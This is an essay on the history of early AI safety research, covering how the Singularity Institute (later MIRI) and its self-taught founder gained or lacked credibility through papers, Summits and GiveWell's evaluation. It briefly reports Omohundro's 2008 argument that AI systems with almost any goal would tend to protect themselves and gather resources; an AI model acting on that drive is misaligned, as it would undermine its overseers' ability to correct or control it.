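# Credibility without academic credentials in early AI safety research

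## Credentials, credibility and the people who began AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially those more capable than people, from doing serious harm. Universities, companies and governments now employ people to do it. The field began around 2000 on a far smaller scale, and several of its founders had no doctorate, no university post and hardly any papers in scholarly journals. Over the next 25 years, funders, professors and heads of AI companies came to treat some of these founders as experts, but other researchers, many of them in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), never did.

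That history is hard to follow without a distinction between credentials and credibility. A *credential* is a formal mark of competence from an institution, such as a doctorate, a university post or a peer-reviewed paper. *Credibility* is other people's readiness to believe what someone says on a subject. The two usually go together, so a case where they didn't helps show the difference.

In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how government scientists dealt with it, and his study is the main example in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002). The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep behave on those hills and where the rainwater goes, and they had long experience of keeping flocks near the Windscale-Sellafield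 nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judge that in some respects the farmers knew more than the ministry's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Their knowledge gave them no credibility with the scientists who could have used it. People can also lose credibility while keeping their credentials, as the eminent chemist Martin Fleischmann did when most people stopped believing his claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, known as cold fusion.

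### Drawing a line around science

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) gave the name *boundary-work* to the arguments people use to place some work inside science and other work outside it. Philosophers had long looked for a property that all science has and nothing else has. Gieryn, a sociologist, instead studied how scientists draw the line when they have a practical reason to. They pick out certain features of science and say that a rival lacks them.

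The features they pick depend on the rival. John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain, described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion. When he contrasted it with the work of engineers, many of whom had taught themselves in workshops, he described it as theoretical and above mere usefulness. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has both sets of features and Tyndall emphasized the set that suited each contrast.

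The dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is closer to the AI safety case. Phrenologists believed that they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their most vocal advocate in the city, told audiences to test this by their own observation. His opponents replied that only people with the right training could judge claims about the brain, and the philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo. He lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their ranks.

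Gieryn concluded that boundary-work is likely when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, protect its autonomy from outside control, or keep authority and resources for itself. In the last case, the profession labels its rivals "pseudo" or "amateur". If this carries over to AI, machine learning researchers can be expected to call outsiders amateurs mainly once the outsiders compete with them for money or public attention, and to mostly ignore them before that. The researchers would also appeal to different standards against different opponents. The outsiders would respond with their own picture of good science, probably one in which anybody can check an argument. Insiders might also adopt an idea while excluding the people who proposed it.

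None of this establishes who is right. Phrenology was false, but the anatomists' appeal to training would have worked just as well against a true theory. The side with the scientific credentials doesn't always win, either. Tyndall spent years as scientific adviser on lighting Britain's lighthouses, but the authorities followed the engineers instead, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

### Contributing to a field and talking about it

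Collins and Evans, also sociologists, thought their discipline relied too much on this sort of analysis. If "expert" is only a label that people win or lose, the experts can be identified only after the dispute is over, and governments have to decide sooner than that. They proposed to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, and they drew first on their own fieldwork. A sociologist who begins studying physicists has no expertise in their field, but after enough time can hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse their quarrels. Collins and Evans call this *interactional expertise*. *Contributory expertise* is enough to add to the science itself. A reviewer of their later book in American Scientist described the interactional expert as someone who can "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The model was Collins himself, who could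 pass for an expert on gravitational waves in discussion but could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

On this view, the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise even though they had no certificates. Collins and Evans therefore disliked the phrase "lay expertise", which other sociologists use for specialist knowledge that insiders come to accept from people without formal training. They preferred "experience-based experts", because a layman is by definition not an expert. Sometimes such people also have to learn the scientists' language before scientists will listen to them, as AIDS treatment activists did in the United States.

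This is harder to apply to early AI safety than it looks. A self-taught person who reads the machine learning literature and argues well with the people who write it may have only interactional expertise. The obvious test is whether the person's work adds anything, but that requires an existing body of expertise for it to add to. The farmers had experience with sheep, whereas in 2000 nobody, with or without a doctorate, had experience with a machine more intelligent than people, so nobody could have had experience-based expertise in making one safe. Collins and Evans hold that we must decide which fields count before we can decide who is an expert within them, and they admit that they have almost nothing to offer on why astronomy counts and astrology doesn't. AI safety had trouble being accepted as a field that counts. The Oxford researcher Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute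 2005-2024* that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in it.

### How machine learning certifies its researchers

An academic in machine learning normally starts with a doctorate, which takes several years of supervised research and a thesis that examiners approve. After that, conference papers matter more than journal articles. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI as central machine learning conferences. Authors submit a full paper, a few other researchers review it, usually without seeing the authors' names, and the organisers accept a minority of submissions.

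Formally, a person without a degree can publish at these conferences. In practice, they need to know the style, have colleagues who catch mistakes early, and work on something that reviewers recognise as a research problem. The last requirement was probably the hardest to meet in early AI safety. For example, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, tried to assess the field's oldest organisation in 2016, much of the organisation's work fell outside any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy found relatively few people who clearly had the background to judge it.

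Work that has not been peer reviewed tends not to count. Roytburg and Miller, for example, left preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) out of their map of research on AI safety and AI ethics, partly because papers without peer review might not properly represent the research community. That choice was reasonable for their purpose, but a map made this way would also leave out essays on websites and reports that institutes publish themselves, which made up most early AI safety writing.

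Hiring committees and funders count how often later papers cite a researcher's work, although a paper may cite work to criticize it or out of courtesy. Roytburg and Miller consider citation data too noisy to show how a community received a piece of work, so they looked at who writes papers with whom instead.

### The founders and their institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and grew up in Chicago. He left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never went back, and taught himself computer science, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 profile in The New York Times. He did not go to college. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing and considered it part of his charm. Asked by Horgan whether college was overrated, Yudkowsky said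 he saw no reason to doubt the economists who say it has mostly become a "positional good", something valued chiefly because it ranks its owner above other people. He has been given several professional titles, none of them certified by an institution. His own institute described him as an artificial intelligence researcher, he told Horgan that he says "decision theorist" at some parties, and Roytburg and Miller put him among the philosophers.

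In 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced AI. Its early goal was "Friendly AI", meaning an AI with stable goals that are good for people. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Accounts of its first decade differ. MIRI (2025) says technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Open Philanthropy, which had been talking to MIRI's staff for years, understood that for a good part of that time the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, and that it made technical research its primary focus only in 2013. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) fits Open Philanthropy's account somewhat better. The achievements it lists are a set of publications, a few of them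 technical, followed by the conference and a website.

Under the same plan, the institute looked for success in competitions in place of degrees. Its staff meant to find researchers at programming contests and mathematical olympiads, and with more money they would have run a summer programme for students with results such as a top-50 place in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Such results are also formal marks of competence, but they show an ability to solve set problems quickly rather than experience of research.

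The Singularity Institute's academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after what its closing statement called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty. Being at Oxford gave FHI standing that the Singularity Institute lacked, but it also brought constraints. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, who was there from those years until the end, writes that they felt strongly constrained to produce "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant topics, just to pay the bills. Outside faculty members sat on the hiring panels. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

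LessWrong, a public site for discussing rationality, decision theory and AI, opened in 2009. Its roots were partly academic, since it grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI had helped to start in November 2006. By 2011 the Singularity Institute was recruiting supporters on LessWrong and reported that the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month.

Effective altruism is a movement, and now also a research field, that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and put them into practice. Much of its theory came from two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill. GiveWell, which has similar aims, researches which charities accomplish the most with a donation. In 2011 it began advising Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away their money. That collaboration became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a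 separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It became the largest funder of AI safety work, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *Our History*, it had directed over $4 billion across all its causes by mid-2025.

These groups had ties to one another. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI hired Daniel Dewey as an AI safety researcher in 2012, and by 2016 he was an officer at Open Philanthropy, where he spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Outsiders therefore had some reason to discount one organisation's endorsement of another.

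### Did people without credentials really lead the field?

The New York Times profile describes AI safety as a field that Yudkowsky "more or less invented". That is too strong, because quite a few of the early contributors had ordinary academic careers:

- I. J. Good, a mathematician with a Cambridge doctorate, described the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, in 1965.
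- Nick Bostrom, who has a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, was writing about when machines might reach human-level intelligence in the late 1990s, before the Singularity Institute existed.
- Steve Omohundro has a doctorate in physics and had taught computer science at the University of Illinois. He argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
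- Robin Hanson, an economics professor at George Mason University, was an FHI research associate and wrote on Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky.
- Anders Sandberg (computational neuroscience) and Stuart Armstrong (mathematics) both had doctorates when they worked on AI risk at FHI.
- David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind, spoke at the Singularity Institute's conference and then wrote on the subject himself.

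The description does hold in a narrower form, since hardly any of these people had credentials in machine learning. Omohundro came closest. Collins and Evans would give scientists no more authority than any other citizen on technical questions outside their own specialism. By that rule, Bostrom's philosophy doctorate gave him no more authority than Yudkowsky on how learning systems behave. It did help with other parts of the subject, such as what it would mean for a machine's goals to be good, where philosophers are the people with contributory expertise.

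FHI's members discussed AI risk from the start, but Sandberg writes that it was not yet a core part of their academic research. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012, when the Singularity Institute had already worked on little else for a decade. Open Philanthropy, which was otherwise quite critical of the institute, believed that the institute was already writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values in 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. Although academics had many of the ideas first or at the same time, people without credentials built the first organisation that worked on them full-time.

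Its leaders made publishing more research one of their top priorities for 2011 and 2012. They expected it to "improve the credibility of our organization" and so bring in money and better researchers.

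## The Singularity Institute's papers, book chapters and Summits, 2000 to 2012

When the Singularity Institute's leaders set that priority in August 2011, the institute had been publishing for ten years. The same plan listed six "foundational publications" on AI risk and Friendly AI. Only one, a chapter by Yudkowsky in an Oxford University Press book, had been peer reviewed. The other five had appeared online without peer review.

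### Where the papers appeared and who checked them

The institute published much of its early work on its own website. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed what goals a Friendly AI should have, and in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) he worked on how a rational agent should choose when others can predict its choice. No outside editor or reviewer had to approve this work, and Yudkowsky was free to ignore readers' objections. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contains no citations, although philosophers had been writing about its subject for centuries.

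His two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) had to satisfy somebody else. One is about the biases that distort people's judgment of very large disasters, the other about AI as both a danger and a help. The institute counted both as peer-reviewed. Review for an edited book is usually gentler than for a journal, because the editors have often invited the chapter and want the book to come out, and one of the two editors here was Bostrom. It was slow all the same. Yudkowsky wrote the chapters in 2005, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the institute's record and tax filings that an outsider posted on LessWrong. (SIAI stood for the institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.)

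Conferences varied in how closely they checked papers. In 2009, staff and visiting fellows presented four papers at two computing and philosophy meetings, one European and one Asia-Pacific. The institute left all four out of its later count of peer-reviewed work, presumably because organisers of such meetings often pick talks from short abstracts. It did count two papers from a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The AGI conferences had reviewers and published proceedings, but they were a small series for people who already took human-level AI seriously, and most machine learning researchers at the time did not.

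By the end of 2011, the institute had produced five peer-reviewed pieces, none of them in a journal. Yudkowsky wrote four, including the fifth, a chapter in a book on AGI. One of the book's editors, Ben Goertzel, was later the institute's director of research.

MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the institute's fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed work forthcoming that year than they had published in all earlier years combined, with eight pieces compared to five. Research associates, who were not employees, accounted for half of the eight. Staff alone had four pieces forthcoming and four from earlier years. Publishers' delays pushed four of the eight into 2013, but four other papers came out in 2012. The 2012 list at last included journals, among them the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and the philosophy journal *Topoi*.

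Three of the late pieces were chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer dated 2012. Reviewers read the chapters, and the editors also planned to print critical commentaries in the book, according to the book's website, Singularity Hypotheses' *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010). This was unusually open, since reviewers' objections normally stay private. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, co-wrote two of the chapters. He described one as the first summary of much of the institute's main reasoning in clear academic form, apart from an article by the philosopher David Chalmers.

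Peer-reviewed papers could still be wrong. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied 257 predictions about AI that the institute's researchers had collected, including 95 about when AI would arrive. They found little evidence that experts predict AI any better than non-experts, a result that suited an organisation with few credentialed experts. Their paper passed peer review for the Beyond AI conference, and the institute announced it in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). According to a note added there later, the findings rest on an error in the dataset. Conference reviewers seldom recheck data, and these reviewers evidently missed the mistake.

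In the same newsletter, the institute claimed more than 30 research papers. By its own counts, at most 13 of them can have been peer-reviewed. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), it also reported that four people had spent a week on an open problem in Friendly AI. They had not written up their progress but estimated that it would be worth one to three papers if published, which donors had no way to check.

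The institute also gave out a credential of its own, a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at the field's 2012 conference. The prize went to Bill Hibbard, who had a doctorate in computer science from the University of Wisconsin. The newsletter that reported the prize also welcomed him as a research associate.

### Muehlhauser's case for journals

Early in 2011 Muehlhauser was still a newcomer. He had quit an IT job to write about Friendly AI, and he estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally. In his opinion, the academics in that field had not yet reached the point Yudkowsky had reached in 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, unlike almost any other research institute of its age. Its researchers could work faster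 without publishing in journals, but they had not presented their findings in a form that academics would read.

In a post on LessWrong he gave five benefits of changing this:

- Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and an article in a mainstream journal, and would find the institute more credible.
- Its views would look less "cult-like" and more academically respectable.
- Its staff would spend less time on beginners' questions, such as why nobody just programs the AI to maximise human happiness, because they could point to a short article in place of dozens of interlinked blog posts.
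- Able academics who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who would not risk their time on work that had skipped peer review, might help to solve the problem.
- Critics would respond, and some of their criticism would be right.

Only the last two would have improved the research directly. The first two would have improved the institute's reputation whether or not its ideas were any good, though it was reasonable for a small charity to care about its reputation.

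Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal, mostly because he had not tried. He wrote that the easiest way to get published was to be a respected academic at a major university, and the next easiest was to co-author with one. Anybody else, he wrote, had to read hundreds of articles to absorb the style and start with the less prestigious journals.

Muehlhauser used *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as his worked example. In it, Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. Muehlhauser imagined that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were writing up the proposal for a journal. They would first have to say which field the paper belonged to. Only about two dozen works on the subject existed, and their authors used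 different names for it, such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky would pick a name, define it and cite the existing works.

Muehlhauser also thought Yudkowsky's new term "volition" was unnecessary. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that it is in box A and choose that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that your decision was for box A and your "volition" was for box B. Philosophers would say that you wanted box A as a means and the diamond as an end, and that you were mistaken about where the diamond was. They call what you would have chosen with the right information your "informed desire", and have a large and precise literature on it.

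The word "extrapolate" was a bigger problem, because Yudkowsky used it for two things. In the example of the boxes, your end stays the same and only your information improves. But he also extrapolates to what people would want if they had grown up longer together, which could change their ends, so that you might no longer care about diamonds. Philosophers rightly distinguish the two, because a machine that corrects your mistake about the boxes gets you what you want now, but one that acts for a changed version of you might do something you now object to. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky replied that the distinction was useful and that he had left it out because the paper did not go into that much detail.

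The conventional terms also helped readers find existing objections. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member who had developed his own decision theory, searched for the terms and found that some of his objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard among philosophers. Muehlhauser did not know whether Yudkowsky had an answer to these, though a reviewer in 2004 would very likely have asked for one.

Yudkowsky agreed that the paper needed rewriting but was unimpressed by the rest. He had opened one of the philosophy papers Muehlhauser linked to and given up after a couple of pages. He suggested that publishing in a philosophy journal would let academics discuss an idea without losing face, but that someone would then have to write a second essay for the people who actually wanted to understand it. The audiences he cared about were the general public and competent AGI researchers. Muehlhauser replied that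 he found academic philosophy easier to follow than *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. One reader agreed with him, and a few others said the philosophy papers they had read were mostly clear. Muehlhauser also pointed out that researchers in AGI and machine ethics read journals too, such as *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The institute also had only two people who could write such papers, Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, and Yudkowsky was busy with a book.

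### The case against

Muehlhauser soon listed some opposing arguments in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. Articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have received more attention and done more good than journal articles. Journal articles required a lot of time, money and expertise. Novel work was harder to publish in journals, and reviewers had biases. Finally, it was easier to work with established academics and influence them, as Shulman was already doing, than to become one.

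The commenters' evidence on the first point was mixed. One had just read a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation whose author named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. So an unreviewed web report could reach a leading philosophy department. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters had overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in citations. But Google Scholar mostly counts citations by academics, who prefer to cite books and journals, so the counts are weak evidence of which had more readers. Bostrom was not a good example for the institute either, because he had a post at Oxford and generally went on to publish his preprints.

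The best defence of peer review came from a commenter who said it probably turns a fairly good paper into a really good one, because the author revises it in response to detailed criticisms from the journal. Reviewers also keep authors honest. On a website, an author can make unreasonable claims, misstate a rival's position or cite only the convenient literature. A specialist would notice, but a reader from a neighbouring field might not, so it is sensible for that reader to give more weight to a reviewed paper.

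Somebody countered with the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and simply posted the proof online. Others replied that mathematicians later checked and published it, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute waited for this before offering its prize. Another reader wondered whether anybody would have opened the file if Perelman had been just "some guy". The example doesn't transfer well, because mathematicians can check a proof whoever wrote it, but nobody in 2011 could check in the same way whether *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would work.

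As executive director, Muehlhauser chose to publish papers, and in June 2012 he explained why on LessWrong. He expected them to interest clever people whom cheaper methods missed and to reach busy scientists who used peer review as a filter. They would also bring some prestige, show that the institute was capable of serious research, and force its staff to write more clearly. He added that it had not occurred to him to list original research. Almost all the work on Friendly AI happened in conversation. He also said that if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that the institute did not think improved the paper, the institute would drop that journal. It could go elsewhere, whereas a researcher whose career depended on publications might have to make the changes. This freedom saved time but also let the institute avoid criticism it disagreed with.

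### The Singularity Summits

Far more people encountered the institute through its conference than through its papers. It founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the institute's biggest donor. The first Summit was at Stanford University, and later ones were elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area or, in 2009 and 2011, in New York. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, about 25 speakers appeared over two days, usually to an audience of more than 800, and TIME covered the event in a front-page article. The 2011 strategic plan put attendance at about 1,000.

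Admission to the Summit was free at first. The institute began to charge and to take sponsors in 2008. By 2012 a two-day ticket cost $635, and the institute warned in MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the price would rise again. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* put the institute's income from programmes at $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. Most of that was probably from the Summit. Programme income was 30% of the institute's revenue in 2011, but the Summit was expensive to run, and early that year the staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that it made only a slight profit.

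The Summits had impressive speakers. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars, spoke at the first one. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007 and 2012, and Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker also spoke in 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. Robin Hanson gave a talk in 2009 on how society identifies experts and when that works.

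A famous speaker's presence at a Summit showed a willingness to be seen there, which had some value for an organisation that worried about looking like a cult, but it did not show agreement with the institute. Critics spoke as well. John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke in 2012 about AI and the "barrier of meaning". Much of the programme was unrelated to AI risk. The 2010 talks included ones on animal intelligence, medical resuscitation and a strain of mice that can regenerate tissue. A speaker on mouse regeneration was not qualified to vouch for *Timeless Decision Theory* and was not asked to. Karnofsky (2011) told the staff that few of these impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission.

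The institute's leaders observed in their plan that a record of prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit popular speakers. After a few years, then, speakers accepted partly because others had done so before, and only partly because of what they thought of the institute.

The outsider who went through the tax filings thought the Summit made the subject more respectable, so that experts who feared social condemnation would be more willing to work on it. He decided to donate, mainly on the evidence that the institute managed its money carefully and ran a conference well. He could read about both in public documents, but he still asked how donors would ever verify the value of the core research.

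### David Chalmers, from speaker to author

Chalmers is the clearest case of a Summit speaker who went on to do academic work on the subject. He had been interested in it since he was a student, but he wrote in a footnote to *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) that the invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York made him think about it further. The resulting article takes up 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He also tried out the material at universities, including New York University and the Australian National University. The Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) advertised a version at Oxford in May 2010.

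Chalmers's central argument is I. J. Good's, set out in steps. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it will be able to design one more intelligent than any people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first. The second can repeat the step, and so on, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. He concluded that such machines will exist within centuries unless something specific prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them.

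The institute had made similar arguments for years. Chalmers added his reputation and careful reasoning in the style that philosophers expect. The journal invited commentaries and devoted two special issues to them. He had 26 contributions to answer in his reply, *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012). The same volume included the article by Shulman and Bostrom that gave the institute's staff a place in an established journal. The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* also used his essay to explain why their book was needed.

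Muehlhauser's fourth reason against journals had some merit, because one invitation to a philosopher got the subject into a journal sooner than the institute's own papers did. It also meant that the argument was checked as philosophy. Chalmers and his reviewers could judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but whether a slightly more intelligent machine could design a better one, and how much better, is a question about AI engineering, which was not their field.

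### Did any academics rate the research?

In late 2011 Muehlhauser invited questions from LessWrong readers. One asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and asserted that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. The reader argued that this mattered because Yudkowsky had said in his latest Summit talk that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI. If so, the reader reasoned, researchers in AI and machine learning ought to be able to recognise good work by the institute, and they did not.

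James Miller, an economist who was writing a book on the subject, answered that he had read most of Yudkowsky's work and had an extremely high opinion of it. Shulman said that Chalmers considered the decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to academics. He added that Omohundro and Bostrom had found the institute's work helpful for their own, and he mentioned two younger philosophers, one of whom wrote the dissertation that cites *Creating Friendly AI*. He conceded that these people were a minority and that nobody on the staff had a doctorate, but he thought the support "not negligible".

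His list refutes the reader's claim as worded but not the argument behind it, because Omohundro was the only person on the list with much of a background in AI. Several of the others also had ties to the institute. Chalmers, Miller and Bostrom had spoken at the Summit, as had Omohundro, and Bostrom ran the institute's closest ally. Shulman was also reporting Chalmers's praise second-hand, whereas other decision theorists could have examined a published assessment.

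Muehlhauser posted his own answers in December under his user name, in lukeprog (2011), *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. A commenter called bryjnar asked where the progress was if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Bryjnar thought *Timeless Decision Theory* was a step in the right direction and would benefit from being submitted to a journal. Muehlhauser said he "couldn't agree more" that the institute would seem to lack rigour until it published. He listed four papers he had written or was writing, and granted that only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. The others were summaries, which he thought had to come first because nobody had yet set out the basics clearly.

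Secrecy made it harder for the institute to gain credibility. Shulman had said that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that might help somebody build AGI. As bryjnar noted, the institute needed people to take it seriously but might be unable to show them why they should. Outsiders could not tell whether it had important secret results or none. Another commenter suggested that it be visibly rigorous on topics that were safe to publish, so that people could give it some credit for its unpublished work.

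The longest argument under the post was about the leaders' habit of dropping "the" from the institute's name, as in "at Singularity Institute". A commenter named komponisto complained that this made them sound like a fly-by-night company, and estimated that it doubled the odds that the whole thing was a scam, although those odds had been low to begin with. Many people who could not judge the institute's decision theory could judge a small detail like this.

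### The sale and the new name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), an educational organisation Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it was buying the Summit from the institute, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Neither side gave a price. The tax data show $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in 2010 or 2011, and most of this probably came from the deal. The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers.

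Muehlhauser told supporters that for 12 years the institute had "largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He declared that mission "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". His description of those years is strong evidence for Open Philanthropy's account of them over MIRI's later one, in which technical research was the main focus from the start.

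The sale required the institute to change its name, and it tested possible names on people it hoped to hire. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI), and compared it with the plain names of respected places such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. By then it was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, who would care how the name looked on a CV.

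## GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, 2012

By 2010, some of GiveWell's followers were asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute for them. Deciding whether to donate meant judging the whole institute, while a journal reviewer only has to judge a paper. Holden Karnofsky took on the evaluation. He had worked at a hedge fund before co-founding GiveWell and, by his own account, knew very little about AI research.

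### First contacts

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and enormous possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still didn't consider the institute a strong choice for donors. He had read LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and talked to Michael Vassar, the institute's president, and he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

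Paul Crowley, a reader, asked how a charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that makes human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky answered that the arguments for charities of the second kind seemed equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people involved. He trusted projects more when they expected some tangible result fairly soon, because their staff could find out if they were wrong. He also worried about "Pascal's mugging", LessWrong's name for being talked into paying for a tiny chance of something enormous. Another reader, Nick Beckstead, pointed out that a single vote in a swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and that such low odds don't make voting foolish. Karnofsky had no objection to small probabilities if somebody could estimate them, but he could not estimate the institute's chance of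 success.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows, with a few others present. According to his notes, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had brought in $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for more funding. Karnofsky said he accepted many of its controversial premises but saw few "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He suggested patents, publications and commercial products, and he doubted that the institute's existing publications were relevant because they were in philosophy. The staff replied that they were trying to get into journals. Yudkowsky had also once been developing a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed people, but he had decided it was the wrong problem. The staff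 were wary of products because anything useful for building AGI might help somebody build a dangerous one. Karnofsky thought speech recognition or translation software would be harmless and bring in money and prestige.

Supporters disliked the interview. In the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader thought Murray seemed unprepared, though another was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point about achievements. Muehlhauser later said Murray's answers had not represented the institute well. Louie Helm, who became its director of development in September 2011, called it "a complete lie" to describe the conversation as an interview with the institute. He compared the conversation to asking a random boy scout about the funding needs of the Boy Scouts of America. He believed Karnofsky had picked Murray himself and had not shown the notes to anyone in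 charge.

Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both sent corrections before Karnofsky published the notes. Helm thanked him and said he hadn't known. So the institute had chosen a poor spokesman, and two of its officers had seen Murray's answer about funding and left it in.

Karnofsky next questioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. In their exchange, which both edited for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky compared the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said that people looking for a cure for a terminal disease would not demand commercial by-products as well.

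Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate a team with few technical credentials. Tallinn answered that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for the staff's intelligence and grasp of the problems. His technical experience was in software rather than AI research, however, and he was already a donor. Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser later described Looks similarly but then corrected himself, because Google didn't really have an AGI team.

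Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened.

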